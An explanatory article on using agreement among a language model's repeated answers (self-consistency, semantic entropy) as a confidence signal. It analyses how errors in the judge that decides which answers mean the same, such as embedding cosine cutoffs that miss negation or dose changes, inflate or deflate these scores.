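# Can agreement among AI answers be trusted when a model decides which answers are the same?

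## How is agreement among a model's answers measured and used?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, generates its answers partly by chance, so it can give different answers to the same question. Researchers and software makers use this variation as a check. They ask the model a question several times and treat wide agreement among the answers as a reason to trust the answer and wide disagreement as a warning. The check is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the right answer beforehand. In its simplest form, it also needs only the model's text output, not access to its inner workings.

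Two answers in ordinary prose seldom match word for word, so another model usually decides whether they mean the same thing.

### Drawing the samples

A language model builds text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. Near zero, the model gives almost the same text every time; at higher settings, the wording varies and often the content does too. Each answer generated this way is called a *sample*.

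There is no agreed number of samples. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten at temperature 1, plus one at temperature 0.1 to serve as the model's actual answer, whose correctness they wanted to predict. A blog post of the same title from their Oxford research group, OATML, suggests that about five is plenty. But a small sample can miss less common answers by chance. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all give that answer about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power).

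It is less clear how much the temperature matters. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) found that it could change the results significantly, while the 2024 paper reports no particular sensitivity to the details of sampling. In any case, nine matching answers out of ten mean less at a low temperature, because the low temperature itself makes the samples more alike.

### Judging which answers are the same

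Answers to some questions are easy to compare. On a multiple-choice test, each sample ends in a letter, and two samples agree if the letters match. Arithmetic is nearly as easy, because a few lines of code can extract the final number from each answer and compare the numbers. The code must still recognize the same amount written in different ways, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10", an example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to measure a model's uncertainty.

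Exact string matching would count "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" as total disagreement, although all three give the same answer. Measuring agreement in free text therefore requires an *equivalence judge*, a model or rule that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Three kinds are in common use.

The cheapest relies on *embedding similarity*. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and training pushes texts of similar content towards similar lists. Treating the two lists as arrows *a* and *b*, the software computes the cosine of the angle between them:

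cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If it clears a fixed cutoff, the two answers count as the same. The cutoff is largely the programmer's choice. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of such cutoffs in working software, lists a default of 0.8 in LlamaIndex's tool for checking answers and 0.95 in LangChain's filter for redundant documents (both are popular toolkits for building on language models). The scale also varies. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) rescales the cosine to run from 0 to 1 with the formula (cos + 1)/2, so a score of 0.8 there corresponds to a plain cosine of only 0.6. A cutoff is hard to interpret without knowing its scale and embedding model.

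An *entailment model* takes two texts and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. This task is called natural language inference (NLI). Two answers usually count as the same only if each implies the other. "It launched on 1 October 1998" implies "It launched in 1998", but the shorter answer does not imply the longer, so they count as different. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), for instance, requires the entailment model to give implication a probability above 0.5 in each direction. Because an answer like "Paris" claims nothing on its own and so implies nothing, Kuhn and colleagues joined the question to each answer before comparing them.

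The remaining option is to ask a general-purpose language model to compare the answers. Farquhar and colleagues gave the model the question and two possible answers, asked whether the first semantically entails the second, and told it to reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". They also tried a dedicated entailment model, but settled on GPT-3.5 with this prompt. OATML describes using a language model as the easiest option, though a bit more expensive.

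The software uses the judge to sort the samples into *answer groups*. The first sample starts a group. The software compares each later sample with one member of every existing group, adds it to the group where it finds a match, and starts a new group if it finds none. Comparing with one member is enough if sameness carries over, so that when A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. This is true of real sameness of meaning but not of similarity above a cutoff, since A can be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C fall short. The groups can then depend on the order in which the samples arrive. Partly for this reason, some embedding methods form no groups and average the similarities instead.

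### From groups to a score

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia. The ten answers are "Canberra" (three times), "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Australia's capital is Canberra", "The answer is Canberra", "Sydney", "It's Sydney" and "Melbourne". A judge that works correctly sorts them into three groups, one for each city. If it takes the answers in that order and compares each with one member of each existing group until it finds a match, it needs 11 comparisons. Comparing every pair would take 45.

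| Answer group | Samples | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The simplest score is the share of answers in the largest group, here 0.7. This score is called the model's *self-consistency* on the question, a term also used for the practice of returning the most common answer.

*Semantic entropy* takes in the smaller groups as well. In its discrete form, which needs only counts, it is

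H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of samples in group k and the sum runs over all the groups. It is zero when every sample falls in one group, and it grows as the samples spread out. For ten samples the most it can reach, with natural logarithms, is ln 10, or 2.30. The Canberra example comes to 0.80. Had the software compared strings instead of meanings, it would have found eight "different" answers, a top share of 0.3 and an entropy of 1.97, and the model would have looked hopelessly unsure about something it gets right most of the time.

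The original version of semantic entropy weights each sample by the probability the model gave to its words. Those probabilities have been unavailable for many commercial models, so Farquhar and colleagues proposed the discrete version, which they found performs about as well.

The two scores can disagree, and neither is inherently the correct measure. If the samples for a second question split evenly between two answers, its self-consistency is 0.5, worse than Canberra's 0.7, but its entropy is 0.69, better than Canberra's 0.80. This happens because entropy rises with the number of rival answers as well as when the most common answer has a smaller share.

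*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple rule in which the system gives its answer if the confidence score reaches a cutoff and otherwise outputs "I do not know". A system could also show the answer with a warning, or look for supporting documents first. The choice of score and cutoff can change the outcome. On the same ten samples, a rule that accepts any self-consistency above 0.6 accepts "Canberra", while a rule that accepts only entropy below 0.5 makes the system abstain.

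Researchers mostly compare warning scores by their *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require fixing a cutoff. It is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect score gets 1. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, with entropies of 0.80 and 0, and two right ones, with entropies of 0.33 and 0. Of the four wrong–right pairs, entropy orders two correctly, ties on one and gets one backwards, so the AUROC is 2.5/4, or 0.63. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy. The AUROC measures only ranking, not how many accepted answers are wrong, which also depends on the cutoff and on how often the model errs.

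### Where the idea came from and who uses it

Voting among a model's own samples goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models write out their reasoning, sampled 40 attempts at each problem and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the share of samples behind the winning answer correlated with accuracy, and suggested using it to estimate uncertainty. Their method required answers from a fixed set, and they wrote that extending it to open text would require a good measure of whether two answers agree.

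Two groups published measures of agreement in 2023. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which treats two answers as the same if each entails the other, and the Farquhar paper developed it a year later. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) took a passage that GPT-3 had written about a person, drew 20 more from the same prompt, and checked how well they supported each sentence of the first. Versions of the check included one using embeddings, one using an entailment model and one asking a language model a yes-or-no question. These three versions average over the 20 comparisons without grouping the answers.

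The main use is still flagging made-up answers, and ready-made software can now do this. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a free package from the health company CVS Health that draws the samples and returns a confidence score between 0 and 1. Users can choose from several scores, including exact matching, cosine similarity, entailment and discrete semantic entropy. People also run the check by hand. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians, advises submitting a prompt three to five times. In its example, four of five runs put a heart-failure patient at high risk of returning to hospital, which the tutorial treats as a reason for more confidence in the assessment. It adds that a consensus may still reflect the model's bias and that a clinician has to verify it.

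Agreement can also be used to decide whether to send a case to a human or a larger model. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) compares self-consistency and semantic entropy, each from ten samples, as triggers for sending possible hate speech to human reviewers. The signal there should pick out posts on which human annotators disagreed, rather than predict whether an answer is correct. In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025), several small models answer the question, and a large model is used only when their answers differ in meaning.

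Pishehvar and colleagues do the same with repeated samples from one small model, and they calculate when this saves money. Suppose a small-model answer costs 1, a large-model answer costs γ, and the system draws k samples per question and passes a fraction r of the questions to the large model. The average cost per question is then k + rγ. Always using the large model costs γ, so the scheme saves money only if γ > k/(1 − r). With ten samples and 30% of questions passed on, the large model has to cost more than 14 times as much as the small one.

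Besides filtering the answers a user sees, agreement can replace human labels in training a model. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, has the model answer an unlabelled question many times and treats the majority answer as if it were correct. Under this *majority-vote reward*, each sample that matches the majority answer earns 1 and every other sample earns 0.

### The two links that trust depends on

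All these uses rest on the same pair of assumptions, and they can fail separately.

The first requirement is that answers the equivalence judge groups together are the same in whatever matters to the person asking. When the judge gets this wrong, the score reflects the judge's habits as much as the model's answers. Liang and colleagues make the general point that a measure of uncertainty based on meaning is only as faithful as the method used to compare meanings.

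The second assumption is that answers that really are the same are more likely to be correct. It rests on the intuition that errors vary more than correct answers do. Wang and colleagues supposed that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer to a problem, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. Manakul and colleagues argued similarly that a model repeats facts it has learned consistently but varies the ones it makes up. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their method to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. They state that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

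None of the scores above can detect such a *consistent error*, a wrong answer that appears in all or nearly all of the samples. If all ten samples had named Sydney, self-consistency would be 1 and semantic entropy 0, just as if all ten had named Canberra. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a majority vote into the chance error from having a limited number of samples and the bias of the majority that the model would settle on with unlimited samples. Drawing more samples reduces the chance error but not the bias, which in general nobody can detect without information from outside the model.

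## What happens to the agreement score when the judge of sameness errs?

An equivalence judge makes a *false merge* when it groups answers with different meanings, which makes agreement look higher than it is. It makes a *false split* when it separates answers with the same meaning, which makes agreement look lower than it is.

Suppose a nurse asks a model for the daily dose of a drug, and the software draws ten samples. Six say 5 mg and four say 50 mg. A correct judge sorts them into two groups, which gives a self-consistency of 0.6 and a semantic entropy of −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). That is close to 0.693, the maximum for two groups, so most cutoffs would flag it. But if the judge misses the extra zero and treats the two doses as the same, all ten samples fall into one group. Self-consistency then rises to 1 and entropy drops to 0, the same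 scores the model would get if it had said 5 mg all ten times.

Suppose all ten samples say 5 mg, but three phrase it as "one 5 mg tablet each morning" and the judge puts those three in a separate group. Self-consistency is then 0.7 and entropy is 0.611. The system needlessly flags the answer, and someone takes a few minutes to confirm a dose that was the same in all ten samples.

For a drug dose, a false merge is clearly worse than a false split, because it removes the warning when the model is giving two different answers. A false split can be worse when flags are expensive to follow up and mistakes do little harm. Suppose a system draws ten samples from a small model and passes doubtful questions to a model 20 times the price. It saves money over sending every question to the larger model only if it passes on fewer than half of them, and false splits alone could raise the share to half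 or more. False splits can also change the answer when the system returns the most common one. If the judge splits the six 5 mg answers into two groups of three, the four 50 mg answers become the largest group, and the system returns 50 mg.

### From error rates to a score

Errors are hard to trace through the grouping step because one wrong verdict can affect where later answers go. Counting pairs is easier. Ten answers make 45 pairs. In the dose example, 15 of these agree on 5 mg and 6 agree on 50 mg, so the true share of agreeing pairs, *a*, is 21/45, or 0.47.

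Let *s* be the false-split rate, the chance that the judge separates a pair that really agrees, and *m* the false-merge rate, the chance that it merges a pair that really differs. The judge can call a pair "the same" correctly, which happens for a share a(1 − s) of all pairs, or wrongly, which happens for a share (1 − a)m. Together:

judged agreement = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)m

With s = 0.05 and m = 0.30 (also invented), that is 0.44 + 0.16, or about 0.60 instead of 0.47.

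Under the formula, this judge's score ranges from 0.30 when no two answers agree to 0.95 when all of them do. The two kinds of error cancel when a = m/(m + s), here 0.86. Below that point, the score overstates agreement, and the overstatement grows as the answers disagree more, so it is largest for the questions the check is meant to flag.

The same relation holds for any imperfect yes-or-no test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers as right or wrong. A grader that marks 30% of wrong answers as right and 10% of right answers as wrong overstates accuracy whenever the true accuracy is below 75%.

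### Correcting the score, and where the correction fails

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for the true agreement:

a = (judged agreement − m) / (1 − s − m)

In the example, (0.603 − 0.30)/0.65 gives back 0.47. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this calculation as the classic way to estimate how common something is from an error-prone measurement, and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

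*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, applied this correction to judgements of sameness. GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs of review items into similar and not similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it recognized 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. It therefore missed about 13% of similar pairs (s = 0.13) and called about 3% of dissimilar pairs similar (m = 0.03). At those rates, the correction lowers a raw share of 10% similar pairs to about 8%. It would make a raw share below 3.2% negative, so the study sets the corrected share to zero in those cases.

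That study estimated an average over many pairs, which suits the correction, but the correction is less reliable for a single question. Even if the judge's errors were independent and both rates were known exactly, the corrected agreement for the ten dose answers would vary around 0.47 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The noise grows as the denominator shrinks, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge barely separates the two cases. With s = 0.05 and m = 0.85, the denominator is 0.10, so the correction multiplies any error in the observed score by ten.

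A reading of no disagreement is also hard to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the equivalent problem with a language model that looked for defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. The model found only about a fifth of the defect patterns, and on one set it reported no defects. The paper concludes that a near-zero reading from such a judge provides almost no information about the true rate. By the same logic, "all ten answers agree" is weak evidence if the judge misses most differences.

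A bigger problem is that the correction assumes the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration set and the real data. Lee and colleagues show that the share of positive cases can differ between the two without biasing the result, but the error rates cannot. Equal error rates are a strong assumption for judgments of sameness, because a judge may be reliable at telling cities apart but poor at telling doses apart.

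Suppose a judge never merges different answers on 70% of questions and always merges them on the other 30%. Its average false-merge rate is still 0.30. Suppose also that every question has the same six-to-four split as the dose example, with s = 0.05. The measured agreement is then 0.44 on the first kind of question and 0.98 on the second. The average over all questions is 0.60, as before, and the correction recovers the true average of 0.47. But applying the correction to each question separately turns 0.44 into 0.22 and 0.98 into 1.04, which a program would cap at 1. The true value is 0.47 for both kinds of question, so the correction makes the nearly accurate scores worse and leaves the inflated ones at full agreement.

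Even when the rates don't vary, the share of agreeing pairs doesn't determine the entropy. Ten answers split six to four have 21 agreeing pairs out of 45, and so do ten answers split into groups of seven, one, one and one. But the entropy is 0.67 for the first split and 0.94 for the second, and the self-consistency is 0.6 for the first and 0.7 for the second. Counting triples distinguishes the two splits, because all three answers agree in 24 of 120 triples in the first and 35 of 120 in the second.

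Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments*, build a full correction for entropy by first correcting each verdict as above, subtracting m and dividing by 1 − s − m. For three answers, they multiply two corrected verdicts that link them, such as A with B and B with C. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the chance that three answers share a meaning. They do the same for larger sets of answers, up to the largest number of meanings they allow for, then solve for the size of each group. They also prove that when the judge is weak, meaning only slightly more likely to label a matching pair "the same" than a differing pair, entropy gets harder to estimate as more meanings are allowed to be rare. The correction assumes that verdicts err independently, at the same known rates for every pair.

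### Random errors and blind spots

This independence matters a great deal when the software groups the answers. Suppose it compares each of the four 50 mg answers with one representative of the 5 mg group. If each comparison has an independent 0.30 probability of error, all four are merged into the larger group with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. At least one 50 mg answer nearly always stays separate, which keeps the entropy above zero. A lenient rule that accepts a self-consistency of 0.9 would accept the answer if three or four were merged, which happens about 8% of the time.

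The judge that errs on whole questions can't tell the answers apart on 30% of questions, so it counts them all as the same. Full agreement appears 30% of the time, compared with 0.8% with the other judge, although both have a false-merge rate of 0.30. A validation report that gives only this rate doesn't show users which judge they have.

Asking the judge about the same pair several times and taking the majority verdict helps if its errors are independent each time. A majority of three verdicts then lowers the false-merge rate from 0.30 to 0.22, and a majority of eleven lowers it to about 0.08. Repetition doesn't help if the judge has a blind spot, because it gives the same wrong verdict every time.

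Real judges are probably closer to the second case than the arithmetic of independent errors suggests, partly because an embedding or entailment model with fixed weights normally returns the same result for the same two texts. If all four minority samples read "50 mg" word for word, the four comparisons with a given 5 mg answer succeed or fail together.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, study a milder version of the problem. Verdicts still err independently, but the chance of a false merge depends on which two meanings the judge compares. It may, for instance, be higher for close meanings than for distant ones. They prove that, with three meanings and a weak judge, the entropy is harder to estimate than with a single false-merge rate and a single false-split rate, even when all the error rates are known. For some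 of these judges, two spreads of answers with different entropies produce identical averages in all the chained comparisons of up to four answers that the method uses, and only chains of five distinguish them. In practice, someone checking answers usually has ten samples and doesn't know the rates for each pair of meanings, so this kind of correction looks infeasible for individual questions.

### When the order of the answers changes the groups

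Of the score types that Liang and colleagues survey, those built on answer groups require the strongest assumption about sameness. Sameness must be yes-or-no, hold in both directions and, as described earlier, carry over from pair to pair. A judge that errs can break the last condition even if each of its verdicts seems reasonable.

Suppose answer A is "5 mg", B is "5 to 10 mg" and C is "10 mg", and the judge accepts A and B as the same, and B and C, but not A and C. If B arrives first, the other two are compared with it and both join its group, so the entropy is zero. If A or C arrives first, the other ends up in a separate group, and the entropy is 0.64. B comes first in two of the six possible orders, so the same answers and verdicts show full agreement a third of the time.

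Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their judge is slightly "soft" and sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. The same answers can therefore be grouped in more than one way, and the result might depend on the order of comparison. They report no noticeable problem in practice, because most of the judgements they inspected were clear-cut.

Some evidence supports them, at least for averages. *Functional Entropy* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether pieces of generated code do the same thing, and tests the effect of order by reshuffling the ten samples for each problem ten times. The test covered 100 problems in each of two programming languages, with code from both a strong and a weak model. The AUROC hardly changed. The scores from different shuffles correlated above 0.82 in all twelve settings, and above 0.94 in ten of them. These figures include a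 score that averages all pairwise verdicts without forming groups. That score can't depend on order, so any variation in it comes from the judge changing its verdict between runs. Even with a stable AUROC across 100 problems, the order could still decide whether the system raises a flag on a few of them.

Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, suspect that comparing an answer with only one member of a group also makes false merges more likely, because a single wrong verdict is enough to let the answer in. When they asked a model what "The Old Lady of Threadneedle Street" is, one sample replied "A nickname; what was it really?", and the method of Kuhn and colleagues put that reply in the same group as "Bank of England".

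Their alternative compares a new answer with every member of a group and averages the results. It also counts two answers as matching if either implies the other, so extra detail in one doesn't cause a false split. With GPT-4 grading correctness, this raised the average AUROC from 0.85 to 0.88 on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, and from 0.952 to 0.958 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The averaging should reduce false merges, but the one-way test can cause them, because an answer now matches a longer one that adds something important.

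*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses the whole table of pairwise verdicts at once. It relies on spectral clustering, which groups items by their overall pattern of links, to remove the judge's errors. This can correct scattered errors. If the judge mistakenly matches a 50 mg answer with one 5 mg answer but not with the other five, those five verdicts reveal the mistake. But if the judge can't tell the doses apart, every pair matches, and the table is the same as it would be for ten answers that agree.

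### What ten samples miss even with a perfect judge

Ten samples can miss a less common answer, as in the earlier example of a model that gives one answer 90% of the time. If the other 10% all goes to a second answer, the true entropy is 0.33, but estimates from ten samples average only 0.27. Self-consistency has a similar bias when the top answers are almost equally likely. If a model is split evenly between two answers, the larger group holds 62% of ten samples on average, not 50%. The share of agreeing pairs doesn't have this bias, which is one argument for scores that average over pairs.

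McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the effect with five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions. A model's true semantic entropy is unknown, so they used the value from 100 samples instead. The value from ten samples was lower on average. The error was largest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that can have up to 15 reference answers, where a small sample can miss more meanings. If the second most common meaning were half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent as the first, and so on, five meanings would be enough for the rarest to appear less than once in ten samples on average.

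McCabe and colleagues take part of their remedy from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen only once in a survey to estimate how many the survey missed. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, one of the ten samples named Melbourne and was the only answer in its group, so the classic estimate is that about 10% of the model's answers belong to groups the sample missed. McCabe and colleagues combine this with a second estimate based on an entailment model's scores. On BioASQ, the mean squared error fell from 1.64–2.04, depending on the model, to 0.69–0.83. The adjusted entropy also identified wrong answers better than the ordinary entropy did.

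No adjustment removes the problem entirely. McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA* that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, and that estimators with little bias may vary more from sample to sample.

McCabe and colleagues took the answer groups as given, but they note that false splits raise the entropy. A system can understate the spread because it drew few samples and overstate it because its judge is too strict, and these errors may happen to cancel, so that the total looks about right. The ecological method can add to the overstatement, since a false split often leaves an answer alone in its group, which the method counts as a sign of more unseen answers. A false merge has the opposite effect. Once the judge has put all ten dose answers in one group, no answer stands alone, and the ecological part of the estimate adds nothing.

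### How many labelled pairs a check needs

To find out how often a judge errs, people have to label pairs by hand and compare their labels with the judge's. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples for each of two datasets and reported one accuracy figure per dataset, 92.7% for TriviaQA. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the errors were false merges. If, say, only a fifth of the pairs truly differed, the judge could have wrongly merged anywhere from none to about 36% of those and still been 92.7% accurate overall.

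Only pairs that truly differ count toward the false-merge rate. A judge with a real false-merge rate of 3% would get 100 such pairs all right with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no errors in 100 pairs therefore leaves a rate of up to about 3% possible, at 95% confidence. When there are no errors, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of pairs, so a limit of 1% takes about 300 pairs. If only one pair in five truly differs, a random draw must contain about 500 pairs to yield 100 that do. Seeking out disagreeing pairs on purpose reduces the number needed.

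Even a few observed errors raise the upper limit on the true error rate quickly. GPT-5.4 merged 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in the study of AI reviewers. That is an observed rate of 3.2%, but by the same standard the true rate could be as high as about 8%. Correcting a score takes more labels than setting a rough limit. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled examples, half positive and half negative, make the 95% interval narrower than 0.1 for a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.3, a false-negative rate of 0.1 and a raw score of 0.3. Their calculation assumes the judge can be applied to unlimited data.

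These numbers hold only if the pairs are independent tests. A hundred pairs taken from ten questions may be worth little more than ten tests if the judge tends to be right or wrong on a whole question. With ten independent tests and no errors, the limit is about 26%, compared with 3% for a hundred. The labelled pairs also have to differ in the way that matters for the intended use. A judge that separates 100 pairs of cities may still treat 5 mg and 50 mg as the same answer, and measuring how often it does so requires pairs that differ in dose.

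## Do embedding similarity scores measure meaning or wording?

An embedding model can place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives the example of the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to the original. Cao then negated the original and compared cosine similarities from nine embedding models. Eight scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, by up to 0.12, and the ninth gave both 0.95.

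Part of the reason is that reversing a sentence usually changes less of its text than paraphrasing it does. For example, the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" is reversed by changing two words, to "Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness". The paraphrase "Don't dose anyone complaining of a tight chest" keeps the instruction but shares only the word "chest" with the original. The Jaccard index, a common measure of shared wording, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that appear in either. Compared with the original, the reversal scores 9/13, or 0.69, and the paraphrase scores 1/18, or 0.06.

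Training adds to the problem because encoders learn what words mean from the words around them, and opposites tend to appear in the same surroundings (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*). The standard scale for human similarity ratings also gives a fairly high score, 0.6 out of 1, to sentences that are roughly equivalent but differ in something important.

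An equivalence judge built on such an encoder can make both kinds of error at once, merging the reversal and splitting off the restatement.

### Holding the wording constant

Cao's example doesn't show whether encoders miss negation itself or simply respond to how much of the text has changed. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Scott Frias separates the two with a set of matched pairs. Each of 20 starting texts has four variants, which make either the same decision or the opposite one, in either close or distant wording. That gives 80 pairs. Half of them test whether two hypotheses are the same, and half test whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Here is how the four cells could look for the drug instruction (the examples are illustrations, not taken from the audit):

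| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Withhold the study drug from every participant who mentions chest tightness | Don't dose anyone complaining of a tight chest |
| Opposite decision | Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness | Keep dosing anyone complaining of a tight chest |

Both variants in the first column have an overlap of 0.69 with the original, and both in the second have 0.06, so comparing variants within a column tests sensitivity to meaning. Comparing within a row tests sensitivity to wording. AUROC here measures how often cosine similarity ranks a pair from one cell above a pair from the other.

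Frias tested nine configurations of seven encoder models. All nine separated close from distant wording almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.975 to 1.000. They separated same from opposite decisions less well, with AUROCs from 0.440, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.815. The gap is partly due to how much the "close" and "distant" texts differed. When Frias compared pairs with smaller differences in overlap, the wording AUROCs fell to 0.62–0.93.

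Some encoders can distinguish reversals from paraphrases when the wording is similar. When both shared about 72% of their words with the original, the two best encoders separated them with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. The claim that embeddings can't represent negation is therefore too strong, although the uncertainty is large with ten pairs per cell. The 95% interval for the 0.90 result runs from 0.73 to 1.00.

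A badly built test set can completely hide an encoder's ability to tell paraphrases from reversals. People who write test pairs by hand tend to produce reversals with similar wording and paraphrases with different wording. When Frias kept only those two kinds of pairs, the AUROC was exactly zero in 13 of 18 cases, meaning every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase, and at most 0.04 in the rest. The same encoders had reached up to 0.815 on the balanced set.

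The effect also misled Frias, who at first believed that reversals move an embedding far less than restatements do. Reversals moved it less in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. But with wording held constant, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

The unbalanced comparison still matters in practice because real inputs may well resemble it. The audit didn't test repeated answers from one model, which are a somewhat different case. A model often reuses its own phrasing, so answers that disagree may differ in a single number, such as "The daily dose is 5 mg" and "The daily dose is 50 mg." Answers that agree may be just as close in wording, or one may be a short phrase and another a paragraph. How well an encoder does then depends on how common each of these kinds of pair is.

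### What a fixed cutoff does

A judge that sorts answers into groups needs a cutoff as well as a good ranking. Frias took five cutoffs from shipped software and a vendor's advice (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) and applied each to all nine configurations on both tasks. Frias measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of agreeing pairs accepted and the share of disagreeing pairs rejected. A judge that accepts every pair gets 0.5. The 90 results ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

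Even the better encoders did poorly, because the best similarity cutoff for closely worded pairs typically differed by about 0.26 from the best cutoff for distantly worded ones. A cutoff high enough to reject a sentence that reverses the meaning in nearly the same words also rejects most restatements that preserve the meaning.

Cutoffs don't carry over from one encoder to another either. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs. People had rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8 for similarity, but a cosine cutoff of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of them with one encoder and 84.5% with another. To correct for this, Tacheny fits a curve for each encoder that converts its cosines to the human scale. The share of accepted pairs that people had rated at least 0.8 ranged from 29% to 73% across encoders before the conversion, and from 79% to 86% after it.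 But the curves never swap the order of two pairs, so a paraphrase that scored lower than a reversal before the conversion can't score higher afterwards.

Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found the same problem at PayPal, as they report in *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*. Their system reuses a stored answer when a new question means the same as an old one. Questions that differed only in the year, or in asking about "revenue growth" instead of "revenue decline", often had cosine similarities above 0.95. In a test with 200 questions, the similarity check alone would have accepted all 146 that differed in meaning from the stored question and rejected 7 of the 54 paraphrases, for a balanced accuracy of 0.44. They chose hard questions for the test, so this figure is a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic.

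To fix this, they kept the similarity check as a first filter and added separate checks. A stored answer must now match on entities (such as region and time period), the kind of analysis requested, and direction, and it must not be out of date. With these checks, the system accepted none of the 146 wrong matches.

### A deployed check that caught none of 56 edits

Frias also audited a check in a working system for AI agents that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check raised no alarm for any of 56 edits that broke an instruction's meaning. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608.

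The lowest score among the 56 bad edits was 0.832, so the cutoff was far too low to reject any of them. Raising it would hardly have helped, because the 15 faithful rewrites, all of which the check also accepted, had cosines of 0.869 to 0.993, within the range of the bad edits. Even a cutoff chosen with hindsight reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.57 on the first set of edits and 0.55 on the second. The system's encoder was among the weakest in the matched test, which probably worsened the results.

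At least one kind of edit was harder than negation. The table gives the AUROC for each kind. A value below 0.5 means the harmful edits tended to score as *more* similar to the original than the faithful rewrites did.

| Kind of edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

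*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025), by another group, supports the result for quantities. It tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two possible answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The encoders placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This task is harder than noticing that two answers contain different numbers, since the encoder has to capture which number satisfies the condition. For doses, it would be safer to compare the numbers and units directly, as with arithmetic answers.

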